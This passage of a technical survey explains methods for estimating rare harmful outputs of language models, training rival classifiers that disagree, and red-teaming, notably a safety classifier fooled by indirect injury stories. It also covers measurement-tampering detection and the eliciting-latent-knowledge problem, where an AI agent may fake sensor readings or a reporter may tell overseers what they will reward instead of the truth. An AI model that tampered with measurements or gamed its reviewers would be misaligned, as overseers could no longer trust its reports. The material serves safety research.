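Both methods must find at least one input that triggers the event. Wu and Hilton also wanted estimates that would work when nobody can find one. They recorded the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes, at the last stage before it picks a token. They split each activation into two parts, the component along one direction that matters for the target token and the remainder. Pairing every component with every remainder turned 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Their estimate was the share of these that would produce the target token, which is right only if the two parts vary independently. For comparison, they also used a simpler method. They fitted a bell curve to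 the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, and calculated the probability from its tail.

Wu and Hilton reported errors as squared differences between logarithms. Converted to factors, the typical errors on the four-layer model were:

| Method | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 14-fold |
| Bell curve | 12-fold |
| Recombined activations | 9-fold |
| Importance sampling, position by position | 7-fold |
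| Importance sampling, random walk | 5-fold |

The best method was therefore useful for telling a probability of one in a million from one in a hundred million, but not from one in two million. Even these figures overstate how accurate the methods would be in practice, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's raw estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) points out that a tester in practice wouldn't have those true probabilities.

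Extrapolation did worse here, but Wu and Hilton give an example where it should do better. Suppose a model computes a 256-bit hash of its input (SHA-256), and the rare event is one particular hash. Nobody can find an input that produces it, so importance sampling returns zero. Treating the hash as random immediately gives a sensible estimate of 1 in 2²⁵⁶. Some researchers avoid sampling entirely and compute estimates from a network's weights.

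### Reweighting whole responses

The models in those experiments always chose their top-scoring token, so all the randomness was in the input. Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the other kind of rarity, in which the prompt is fixed and the response varies. Their q is an unsafe version of the same model:

1. Average the model's activations over unsafe examples and over safe ones, and take the difference.
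2. Add this difference to the activations while the model writes, which makes harmful responses more likely.
3. Stay close to the original model by blending the two versions, or by handing back to the original after the first few tokens.
4. Choose the strength of each adjustment on a tenth of the requests, aiming for the least noisy estimate.
5. Sample responses from the unsafe version and weight each harmful one by how likely the original model was to write it, divided by how likely the unsafe version was.

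Estimates from 1,000 responses per request generally agreed with those from brute-force sampling of 10,000. The team needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force required, and 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

The brute-force figures are a rough standard, though. A harmful response with a probability of one in 1,000 turns up about ten times in 10,000 attempts, and ten hits are compatible with anything from about 0.5 to 1.8 per 1,000. The team left out requests for which brute force found nothing, because it had no figure to compare with. One of its estimates for Phi-4 is five in a trillion, so brute force would need about 200 billion responses to produce one hit on average.

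Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, also reweight responses but don't need an altered model. They cut a response at a random point, have the original model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result so that extreme responses gradually become more common. They then combine runs that use different strengths of this bias. They tested the method on a small model trained on children's stories, where the rare event was a story that is very hard to read.

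### Reaching a rare event in stages

A probability of one in 10,000 is also one in ten, four times over. If F₁, F₂, …, Fₘ are increasingly severe events, each contained in the one before, then

P(Fₘ) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(Fₘ given Fₘ₋₁).

Each factor can be large enough to measure with a modest sample. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) uses this successive conditioning to estimate how often random prompts make a model write far too much. The method draws 1,000 prompts and keeps the 100 that produce the longest responses. It generates new prompts by making small random changes to these, rejecting any whose response is shorter than the cutoff, until there are 1,000 again. It then keeps the 100 with the longest responses and repeats the process.

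For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the cutoffs rose from 492 tokens to 1,022 and then 2,243. In the last group, 23.3% of responses reached the target of 6,000 tokens, so the estimated probability of a response that long was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or about 2.3 in 10,000. This took 3,700 runs of the model, while random sampling would have needed about 430,000 to collect 100 such responses.

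Eshra and colleagues checked the method against random sampling in four cases, running it five times in each. In all four, the average estimate fell inside the 95% interval from random sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities those comparisons covered. The method needs only the model's responses, so an outside auditor could use it on a commercial model.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply a related idea to responses as the model writes them. They start many responses to one prompt and give each an equal share of a total weight of 1. Every few tokens, they pause and sort the unfinished responses into groups, using the model's activations early on and a score for the unwanted behaviour later. They copy responses in small groups and drop some in large ones, then divide each group's weight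 equally among its members. The estimated probability of the behaviour is the combined weight of the finished responses that show it. Copying a response gives it more chances to show the behaviour without inflating the estimate, because the group's total weight stays the same.

On one story prompt, a little over a million random responses gave a reference probability of 1.24 in 100,000 for a toxic continuation, an estimate based on only about 13 toxic stories. The best version of the weighted ensemble used 14,336 responses per run and averaged 1.25 in 100,000 over 40 runs, an error of 1%. But the standard deviation between runs was 2.07 in 100,000, larger than the probability itself, so any single run could be badly wrong. Random sampling with the same number of responses would have had a standard deviation of about 2.9 in 100,000, and about 84% of its runs would have found no toxic stories.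 The ensemble therefore improved on random sampling by roughly as much as doubling the sample would. When the team grouped responses by toxicity score alone, the method did worse than random sampling.

On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, where the events were more common, the ensemble used 1,024 responses and was off by 14% to 26% from a reference based on 10,000 responses. Angell and colleagues' method was off by 31% to 129% in the same comparison.

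Parulekar and Liu's staged method moves a model's activations step by step towards the region where the model outputs the target token, while keeping them plausible under a distribution fitted to ordinary activations. They tested it on Wu and Hilton's small transformers. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling over inputs often found no input that produced the token and gave an estimate of zero. Recombining activations avoided zeros but gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest events. The staged method was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token.

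The better method depended on the penalty for each kind of error. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the staged method usually did better. Recombining activations did better when underestimates were penalized much more, because it tended to overestimate. For a failure that must not happen even once, a method that tends to overestimate may be the better choice.

### Forecasting the worst query

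A tester who has measured the risk of a few thousand queries can use extreme-value forecasting to estimate the risk of the worst of several million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) uses this method. According to Parulekar and Liu, the paper starts with the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour under repeated sampling, then forecasts how the risk grows as the number of queries increases.

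Let F(τ) be the share of queries whose risk is at most τ. The chance that at least one of n independent queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

If one query in 100,000 exceeds τ, the chance of at least one such query is about 1% in 1,000 queries and over 99.99% in a million. A test of 1,000 queries will probably include none of these dangerous queries, so the tester can't just count them. The tester can instead use extreme-value theory, because the upper tails of many distributions approach one of a few standard shapes. The tester fits such a curve to the highest risks in the test set and extends it to estimate how often queries exceed τ.

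Measuring the risk of each query by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. According to Angell and colleagues, the Anthropic team therefore measured the probability of one handwritten target response instead. Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of any harmful response. They did this for 30% of 7,725 reworded requests and used the results to predict the worst-case risk in the other 70%. The predictions were close, but this was an easy version of the task because the predicted set was little more than twice the size of the measured set, and both consisted of rewordings of the same 309 requests.

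Extrapolation from the top of a test set works only if the worst queries follow the same trend as the merely bad ones. This condition fails for the scheduling program that treats every fourth year as a leap year. Its answers about 2096 are no closer to being wrong than its answers about 1950, so they can't be used to predict the error in 2100. Sampling in stages also needs a score that rises as inputs get closer to the failure, such as response length, and a sudden switch at a single date provides no such score.

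### What every estimate depends on

All these methods need a judge that recognises a wrong answer. Suppose the judge catches a share c of real failures and raises a false alarm on a share f of correct answers. The measured rate is then

c × r + f × (1 − r).

If r is one in ten million, a judge that wrongly flags only one in 10,000 correct answers will produce about 1,000 false alarms for every real failure. People can review the flagged answers and remove the false alarms, but this review won't find the failures that the judge missed. For example, if the judge of a HappyFaces classifier has also learned to read the text, it will approve every answer that a text-reading classifier gives, and the estimated failure rate will be zero no matter how many mixed pictures the tester uses.

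Developers may also change their minds about what counts as wrong. Liu and colleagues estimated the probability of very toxic stories, then lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the same samples. The ensemble's estimates for the broader category were within about 1% to 14% of the reference. Angell and colleagues' method gave estimates that were 58% too low because it had concentrated its samples on the original, narrower target. It would need a new q and new samples for the broader category.

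The estimates depend just as much on where the prompts come from. Eshra and colleagues built their random prompts from the vocabulary of a second language model, and changing that model shifted some estimates by a factor of nearly 100. They present their figures as controlled comparisons between models, not as rates to expect in real use. When Williams and colleagues replaced recent ChatGPT conversations with a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average forecasting error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. Their own replays left out business customers and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts don't cover differences that appear only there. Old conversations also can't show how people will use an ability that the old model lacked.

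In the extreme case, the source gives every divergence input a probability of zero. Random sampling, like held-out test data, then gives the same result for a model that learned the intended concept and one that learned the unwanted concept. Importance sampling can include divergence inputs, but it multiplies each failure on them by p(x)/q(x), which is zero. Sampling in stages keeps only inputs that the source could have produced, which excludes divergence inputs. Extrapolation may return a positive number, but the true rate is zero for both models.

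An estimated failure rate of zero is correct for the source distribution, but it doesn't measure how the model behaves on divergence inputs. If one in 1,000 deployed queries is a divergence input, the model with the unwanted concept will fail a million times in a billion queries. Before deployment, the estimate would have been zero for both that model and the good one.

Wu and Hilton suggest making the source wide enough to give every possible deployment input some probability, then estimating the chance of a failure so drastic that the model couldn't cause it by accident. This replaces a probability of zero with one that may be extremely small. For example, if the factors of RSA-2048 trigger the failure, a source of random digits can produce them, but with a probability below 1 in 10³⁰⁰ per attempt. Importance sampling could raise that probability only if its search factored RSA-2048. Any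 useful estimate would need a method that doesn't depend on having the triggering input.

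## Searching for inputs on which the candidates disagree

Estimating how often two concepts differ takes many inputs, but a single input on which they differ can show which one a model learned. Testers can search for such inputs directly, either by training rival models that fit the same examples and finding where their answers differ, or by having a person or a program look for inputs on which the model fails.

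Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, tried the first approach by recreating the tank story. They fine-tuned (further trained) an existing image model on pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days. The model separated the two sets perfectly, but did much worse on a new, unlabelled batch in which brightness and tanks went together less often. The team's algorithm then produced a second classifier that fit the same training labels in a different way. The two unlabelled pictures on which the classifiers differed most were enough to show that the first relied on brightness and the second on tanks. The post gives no accuracy figures and doesn't describe the algorithm, but other researchers have published similar methods in full.

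### What a well-chosen label saves

Suppose two concepts differ on 1% of inputs and a tester labels randomly chosen inputs. By the rule of three, the tester needs about 3 / 0.01 = 300 labels for a 95% chance of including at least one input on which the concepts differ.

If the tester has both concepts as working programs, one label is enough to tell them apart. The tester runs both programs on unlabelled inputs until their answers differ, and a person labels that input. If the concepts diverge on one input in a hundred, finding such an input with 95% probability takes about 300 unlabelled inputs. If they diverge on one in ten million, it takes about 30 million, but the person still labels only one.

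With more than two candidates, one label can sometimes provide even more information. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that if only one of m equally likely rules predicts the observed label, that label removes log₂ m bits of uncertainty. With yes-or-no labels, this takes luck. Suppose one rule out of 1,024 predicts "yes" and the others all predict "no". The label has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being "yes", and a "no" eliminates just one rule. Choosing inputs that split the remaining rules in half is more reliable, and would identify the correct rule after ten labels.

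### Training rivals to disagree

Testers rarely have the candidate concepts as ready-made programs. Training the same network several times may not produce them either, because networks often settle on whichever rule is simplest to learn. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, introduced a method called DivDis that trains for the difference directly. In their example, the labelled pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand, so a classifier could use either the animal or the background. DivDis also needs a pool of unlabelled pictures, some of which should break the pattern. It works as follows:

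1. Build a network with two or more heads, which are separate output layers on top of shared machinery. Each head gives its own answer.
2. Train every head to give the right answers on the labelled pictures.
3. On the unlabelled pool, train the heads so that one head's answers reveal as little as possible about another's.
4. Keep each head's overall share of "cow" answers close to an expected share, so that no head can satisfy step 3 by always answering "cow".
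5. Rank the pool by how much the heads' answers differ, have a person label the top few pictures, and keep the head that gets the most right.

Step 3 minimises the mutual information between two heads' answers a and b:

Σ P(a, b) × log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))], summed over all pairs of answers.

This measure is zero when the heads' answers are statistically independent, and high when the heads always agree or always give opposite answers. Lee and colleagues wanted to penalise both cases, because a head that just reverses another's answers is using the same features.

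Step 5 is called active querying. Random querying needs more labels, but people can do the labelling before the heads are trained. Sometimes no new labels are necessary. In one test, each image combined a handwritten digit with a car or truck, and heat maps showed that one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. Anyone who knew that the labels were meant to describe vehicles could use the heat maps to pick the right head.

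Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of the Waterbirds benchmark in which the background always matched the bird in the labelled pictures. Its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for a pair of independently trained models. Using labels to choose between the independent models raised their accuracy only to 36.0%, so the labels were of little use when the models did not really differ. With four labels from the new setting, DivDis also beat two other methods that had 128.

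At about the same time, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, published a similar method called D-BAT. It trains one model in the usual way, then trains a second to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on the pool. For each unlabelled input, the second model pays a penalty of

−log [p₁(0) × p₂(1) + p₁(1) × p₂(0)],

where p₁(0) is the probability that the first model gives to answer 0, and so on. The expression in brackets is the probability that the two answers differ. D-BAT would suit an auditor who already has a model to test, since that model can serve as the first of the pair.

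In one of the paper's experiments, each handwritten digit always had the same colour in training. On digits with random colours, an ordinary model was right 12.3% of the time, and the better of the two D-BAT models 90.2%.

### Disagreeing on only part of the pool

Each method favours a particular divergence rate. Daniels and colleagues prove that the correct pair of concepts gets the best possible DivDis score only if the concepts are independent in the pool, which means a divergence rate of 50% when each label is equally common. For D-BAT, the rate must be 100%. In the batch of 1,000 HappyFaces pictures, expression and text differ on 100, but DivDis would favour heads that disagree on about 500, and D-BAT would favour heads that disagree on all 1,000.

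Their own method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), asks the user for a minimum divergence rate, r̄, and pushes the heads to disagree on only that share of the pool. With two heads, labels 0 and 1, and N unlabelled inputs, it repeats these steps:

1. Train both heads to fit the labelled data.
2. For each unlabelled input, calculate the probability that head 1 answers 0 and head 2 answers 1, which is p₁(0) × p₂(1). Do the same for the reverse pattern.
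3. Select the k inputs most likely to show the first pattern (set A) and the k most likely to show the reverse (set B), where k = N × r̄ / 2.
4. Train the heads towards the first pattern on A and the reverse pattern on B, and ignore the rest of the pool.

Let ℓ₁(y) be minus the logarithm of the probability that head 1 gives to answer y, and let ℓ₂(y) be the same for head 2. For n labelled examples, the quantity that training minimises is

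L = (1/n) Σ [ℓ₁(y) + ℓ₂(y)], summed over the labelled examples
 + (1/k) Σ [ℓ₁(0) + ℓ₂(1)], summed over A
 + (1/k) Σ [ℓ₁(1) + ℓ₂(0)], summed over B.

The first line is small when both heads predict the labels correctly. The other two are small when the heads confidently disagree on the selected inputs. In practice, users choose how much weight to give the last two lines.

Suppose that, on some picture in A, head 1 gives answer 0 a probability of 0.6 and head 2 gives answer 1 a probability of 0.7. The picture's contribution, before averaging, is −ln 0.6 − ln 0.7, or about 0.87. If training raises both probabilities to 0.99, the contribution falls to 0.02. ACE therefore turns a slight disagreement into a confident one. It raises the assumed rate gradually from zero, so it starts with the inputs on which the heads already differ most.

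The correct concepts get the best possible score as long as the assumed rate for each pattern is no higher than the true rate. A rate that is right overall can still be too high for one pattern. The 100 mixed HappyFaces pictures split 60 to 40 between the two patterns, but with an assumed overall rate of 10%, ACE would look for 50 of each and push the heads apart on at least ten pictures where expression and text agree. An assumed rate of 8% would avoid this. Daniels and colleagues also offer a version that selects the most likely disagreements of either kind without requiring equal numbers.

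### How well ACE works

Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets with completely correlated concepts, varying the divergence rate in the pool from 10% to 100%. ACE with an assumed rate of 10% did best when the true rate was 10%. With an assumed rate of 50%, it did best when the true rate was 50% or higher but did poorly when the true rate was lower. DivDis performed best at 50% and D-BAT at 100%, as the theory predicts.

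They also used the ordinary version of Waterbirds, in which some labelled pictures break the link between bird and background. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the spread between runs for the worst group. The last column shows how well the method learned the rival concept, background.

| Method | Birds, average | Birds, worst group | Background, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, assuming 50% | 92.8 | 70.9 ± 2.3 | 90.7 |
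| DivDis | 91.0 | 67.7 ± 8.1 | 72.9 |
| ACE, assuming 10% | 88.9 | 53.9 ± 12.8 | 74.0 |
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 51.1 ± 10.2 | 63.1 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 33.1 ± 23.4 | 68.7 |

The best version of ACE beats DivDis in the worst group by less than the spread between DivDis runs, which is only weak evidence that ACE recognises birds better. ACE has a much clearer lead on background, which is useful to a tester because a rival head that has cleanly learned the background will disagree with the bird head on pictures where bird and background really conflict.

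The choice of assumed rate mattered more than the choice between ACE and DivDis. Lowering it from 50% to 10% reduced ACE's accuracy on the worst group by 17 percentage points. Daniels and colleagues suggest trying a range of rates and picking the highest one that doesn't make the loss on held-out data much worse. This method gave a very strong signal on artificial images and a moderate one on real photographs. However, they chose the cutoff for "much worse" using the true rates, which a user wouldn't know.

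### Detecting tampered measurements

In measurement tampering detection, a benchmark task, a model learns to predict several measurements of what an AI agent has done. Good measurements may mean that the outcome is good or that the agent tampered with them to hide a bad one, just as a burglar alarm may stay silent because nobody broke in or because the burglar cut the wire. The candidate concepts, "the outcome is good" and "all the measurements look good", match on a trusted set of examples, where nobody tampers, but differ on some untrusted ones.

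Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on two of the benchmark's datasets, using small language models with 350 million and 1 billion parameters. Tampering can make a bad outcome look good, but in these datasets the agent never tampers when the outcome is good. Daniels and colleagues therefore kept only one of ACE's two disagreement patterns.

The score is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one, so guessing would score 0.5. Probing for evidence of tampering, which trains a classifier to recognise cases where the measurements contradict each other, scored highest on both datasets, with 0.985 on Diamond in a Vault and 0.961 on Generated Stories. ACE scored within 0.01 of probing on Diamond in a Vault. On Generated Stories, it scored lower than probing, higher than DivDis and much higher than two simpler methods.

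Probing depends on examples in which the agent altered some measurements and missed others. ACE doesn't use such examples, so Daniels and colleagues suggest that it could help against an agent skilled enough to alter all the measurements every time. They didn't test it against such an agent.

### When the rivals are the wrong ones

These methods can't learn much from a pool that contains no divergence inputs. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that DivDis and D-BAT both fell to chance accuracy as the share of divergence inputs in the pool approached zero. Even when the pool did contain divergence inputs, an unsuitable share of them lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. If the pool has no divergence inputs but the user of ACE assumes a share of 10%, ACE will still pick out 10% of the inputs and train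 the heads to disagree on them, although both candidate concepts give the same answer.

Heads can also disagree for reasons that have nothing to do with the task. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that this happens when it is easier to tell the pool apart from the training data than to learn a new feature. Suppose all the pool's photographs come from a new camera. A second model could use brightness to find tanks in the old photographs and reverse its answers whenever it detects the new camera. It would fit every label and disagree with the first model on the whole pool without learning anything about tanks.

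If none of the heads has learned the intended concept, labels can only be used to pick the least bad one. Disagreement among the heads doesn't guarantee that any of them has learned it. Suppose the pool has two pictures and the right answer for both is yes. Three heads could answer yes–no, no–yes and no–no. Every pair of heads disagrees on at least one picture, yet none does better than chance. Benoit and colleagues prove that this can happen with a pool of any size, even with nearly twice as many heads as pictures.

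Adding heads didn't help in their experiments either. On the version of Waterbirds without exceptions, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy was 57.1% with either two or five models. DivDis did worse with 64 heads than with a few. The kind of network mattered more, and the best kind depended on the pool. With one pool, D-BAT reached 89.2% using a simple network and 56.7% using ResNet18, an image network. With another pool and the same training data, the simple network got 55.4% and ResNet18 got 77.0%.

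When two heads disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right, so a single label will always seem to support one head, even if neither has learned the intended concept. More labels can reveal that neither has. Lee and colleagues used 16 in most experiments. A head that has learned the intended concept should get nearly all of them right. If the right answers are unrelated to either head's predictions, a score such as 9 to 7 is likely, and the chance that either head gets all 16 right is about 1 in 33,000.

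### Hunting for failures

If the pool contains no divergence inputs, someone has to make them. In adversarial search, a person or program looks for inputs on which a model fails. When people or other models act as attackers, this is often called red-teaming. The attacker needs only a way to recognise a wrong answer, not a rival model. A failure shows that the model hasn't learned the intended concept, but not which concept it learned instead.

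An early large attempt with language models was Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, published in 2022 by the nonprofit Redwood Research. A language model continued short stories, and a classifier had to block any continuation in which someone got hurt. The team trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled story snippets, then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it on the failures:

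- **By hand.** Contractors wrote injuries that the classifier rated as safe.
- **By paraphrase.** The language model GPT-3 reworded the contractors' successful attacks.
- **With a tool.** Contractors used an editor that highlighted the words with most influence on the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

The team compared the first and last classifiers on 100,033 random snippets, of which 2,447 contained injuries. They also timed how long contractors took to find new failures.

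| | First classifier | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in random snippets | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Average time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Random testing, with at least two people labelling each snippet, could not tell the classifiers apart. It found one failure per 50,000 snippets, while a contractor using the editor could find one in less than half an hour. Searching also showed that failures were harder to find in the last classifier. But the search times can't be converted into a failure rate, because contractors could write continuations that the story-writing model would almost never produce.

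The failures suggest what the classifier had learned. In one example that fooled the first version, a character insists that his hand is fine, and his friend replies that it's his only one. The story implies a serious injury without describing it, so a classifier that looks for words about wounds would miss it. The examples that fooled the last version were usually even more indirect.

But the contractors didn't find the worst failures. After the paper came out, one researcher spent about 40 minutes with the editor and produced a story in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier gave the story a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, low enough to let it through. The team later suspected that retraining had partly taught the classifier to recognise the contractors' style of attack, which would slow their attacks without making the classifier much safer.

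The length of an unsuccessful search can still support a limited conclusion. If a contractor finds failures at random moments, on average once every 26 minutes, the chance of finding none in 78 minutes is about 5%. This is the rule of three applied to minutes instead of inputs. Finding no failures in that time is therefore evidence that the model is harder to break than the last classifier was, but only for that attacker using those methods. A different attacker can get very different results, as the exploding eyes example shows.

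Automated search takes less effort, but it also misses inputs. Ziegler and colleagues tried and failed to train a language model to attack their classifier, and their GPT-3 paraphrases could only vary attacks that people had already found. The automatic rewordings by Angell and colleagues (2026) could make a known request far more effective, but they couldn't discover a kind of harm missing from the original list. In Parulekar and Liu's 2026 tests, searches for inputs that produce the rarest tokens often found none, although such inputs existed.

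Many searches use a score to move towards inputs that cause failure, as the contractors did with their editor. Like sampling in stages, that wouldn't find the scheduling program's leap-year error in 2100. Comparing candidates would find it, because a tester who wrote out both leap-year rules and ran them on every year from 1901 to 2199 would see them disagree only in 2100. But the tester would first have to think of the simpler rule, or train a model that learned it.

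Search also tends to find inputs that are hard to judge. The contractors had to fool the classifier with stories that people would still label as injurious, and many of their successes were borderline. Ziegler and colleagues had two other contractors check each success, with a third to break ties. These checks were possible because ordinary readers can usually tell whether someone in a story has been hurt.

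## When the input exists but nobody can check the answer

Ordinary readers could judge the stories that fooled Redwood Research's classifier, but a power-grid plan may be too complicated for reviewers to judge. Training a rival to the model that wrote the plan may only give them a second plan they can't judge.

### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe the standard example of this problem. They wrote it at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit. An AI system guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery, and it chooses its actions as follows:

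1. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
2. People rate the predicted videos, and developers train a model to imitate their ratings.
3. A search tries many sequences of actions and carries out the one whose predicted video gets the best rating.

Some sequences of actions are too complicated for people to follow. One might stop a thief, while another might let the thief take the diamond and put a convincing picture of it in front of the camera. Both videos show a diamond, so both get a good rating. But the predictor could hardly have forecast the second video correctly unless something in its calculations represented the picture.

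The developers would like to ask about it, so they add a reporter, an extra output head that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on simple cases in which people can follow everything and are sure of the answer. At least two reporters would fit all of those cases:

- **The direct translator** finds out where the diamond is according to the predictor's internal model, and puts that into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator checks the points inside the vault.
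- **The human simulator** looks only at the actions and the predicted video, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Can people check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No | Yes |
| A thief tapes an obvious photograph over the lens and takes the diamond | No | No | Yes |
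| A thief fakes the footage perfectly and takes the diamond | No | Yes | No |

Only the last row separates the two reporters, and nobody can label it reliably for the training set. If people labelled it anyway, they would answer "yes" and reward the simulator. Any mistake in the labels favours the simulator, because the simulator copies the mistake and the translator doesn't. If the labels contain no mistakes, the two reporters score equally.

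Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that training would produce the translator, since the predictor has already computed what is going on. The translator doesn't need a complete model of how people reason, so developers might favour it by penalising complicated reporters. But the translator gets longer the more the predictor's representation of the world differs from ours, while the simulator's size depends only on how people see the world. If the predictor represents a room in terms of atoms, even a rule for counting the people in it could be very long.

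This is a worst-case argument. ARC rejects a training method as soon as someone describes a possible predictor for which it would fail. The example therefore shows that correct labels don't guarantee an honest reporter, but not how often real training would produce a dishonest one.

### Why the instrumental policy passes every scored check

Developers could also score the answers that they can't verify, for instance by rewarding those that sound plausible and fit together. Christiano's instrumental policy defeats this approach. Let L(x, y) be the loss, or penalty, that the developers' scoring gives to answer y on question x. The instrumental policy gives whichever answer has the lowest loss, so

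L(x, instrumental answer) = min L(x, y) over all y ≤ L(x, honest answer).

This holds for every question and every scoring rule. The honest policy can tie if the truth always gets the best available score, but it loses wherever the truth looks slightly wrong to the scorer.

If the model that predicts Alice's words follows the instrumental policy and someone asks it whether she is happy, it instead answers a question like "Which answer will the person training me like best?" Christiano thinks this policy may be easier to learn than honesty, because the model only has to learn the substitution, without also learning how to put Alice's thoughts into words.

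The instrumental policy is more flexible than the human simulator. It gives true answers wherever people can check the facts, because those score best. If the developers hire stricter reviewers, it gives the answers those reviewers prefer.

The inequality assumes that the model can predict its score. A weak model that has little information about its own training can't do this well, and an honest model might score higher. Developers can also make the score depend on information the model doesn't have. If they open a randomly chosen vault after the reporter has answered, the reporter's best strategy is to give its best estimate of what they will find. But this works only for vaults they can open and inspect, and a good enough fake would still fool them.

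Christiano suggests that an honest model may need less computation than the instrumental policy, because it just reports what is true, while the instrumental policy may have to compute what is true and then compute what to say. He doesn't know how to use this difference to favour honesty, because developers also want training to favour simple models, and the instrumental policy may be the simpler of the two.

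### When rewarding true answers produces honesty

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem with causal influence diagrams, which are networks of variables whose arrows show what influences what. Some variables describe the world, others are decisions, and others are utilities, which represent the training reward. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides.

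In their main example, a model reads weather reports and answers questions about them. Sunshine, Y, affects the temperature and rainfall in the reports, but nobody measures it directly. The diagram therefore has no arrow from Y to the reward, because developers can't base a reward on something they don't observe. Friedl and colleagues call such a variable latent. If D is the model's answer to a question about Y, then the answer is

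- *truthful* if D = Y, and
- *honest* if D is the value of Y that the model considers most probable, given what it observes.

A football referee's honest call can differ from both the truth and the linesmen's report. If the linesmen are right 99% of the time and the referee trusts them, the referee's call is honest even in the 1% of cases where it is false. A referee who wrongly believes the linesmen have taken bribes may honestly overrule a correct report.

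Friedl and colleagues prove that the honest answers are exactly the truthful ones when the model's observations determine the true value of Y and the model is capable enough. An earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt implies that any model performing almost optimally under every change to its environment must have a nearly correct causal picture of that environment. A model with a fully correct picture would assign the true value a probability of 1. As the model's picture improves, the probability it assigns to that value eventually passes one half, and from then on its best guess is right.

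Rewarding true answers can encourage honesty even in a model that doesn't always know the truth, but it is difficult to find a reviewer who is never wrong. For example, a referee who wants the best record should always report what seems most likely if an infallible video review checks every call after the match.

Random errors by the reviewer do little harm. Suppose a reviewer misjudges a random 10% of yes-or-no answers. True answers then earn the reward 90% of the time and false ones 10%, so a model still earns the most reward by giving true answers. But suppose the reviewer is wrong about only 1% of questions, and those questions are all of one recognisable kind. A model that always gives the true answer earns the reward 99% of the time, while one that predicts the reviewer's verdict earns it every time. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the reviewer makes learnable mistakes during training,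 every model that is optimal under all conditions will simulate the reviewer.

Their impossibility theorem applies when the reviewer makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. A training method that does not favor one model over another when both perform equally well in training may produce the simulator, so it cannot guarantee an honest model.

The theorem gives no probability for the bad outcome, so a method that produced an honest model 999 times out of 1,000 would be consistent with it. Real training methods also have biases, such as a tendency to find rules that are easy to learn, although nobody has shown that these biases make honest models more likely. The theorem also assumes that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so it doesn't cover the problem of identifying a diamond when the model describes the world in terms of atoms.

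### Superhuman answers that a machine can check

Even when a question is too hard for anyone to answer, a proposed answer may be easy to check. One example is the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, all written by an unreleased model. Such a model might have learned the concept "write correct proofs" or the concept "write proofs that mathematicians will accept". The two concepts differ on any proof with an error that mathematicians would miss.

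Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, can expose such errors. A small trusted program called the kernel checks each proof, so nobody needs to trust the proof's source (Freer and Subramanian, 2026, *Lean*). The kernel applies the same rules whether a student or a superhuman model wrote the proof. Checking can take a lot of computing power, though. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines, and a mathematician the company asked to examine it could compile it only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

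That mathematician's account, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), explains what a successful check leaves open. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement in the file, but someone must still make sure that this is the statement the paper claims to prove. For example, someone might write Fermat's Last Theorem as

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3.

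In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, so this is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept the statement but reject any proof of it. A mistake that made the statement too easy would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

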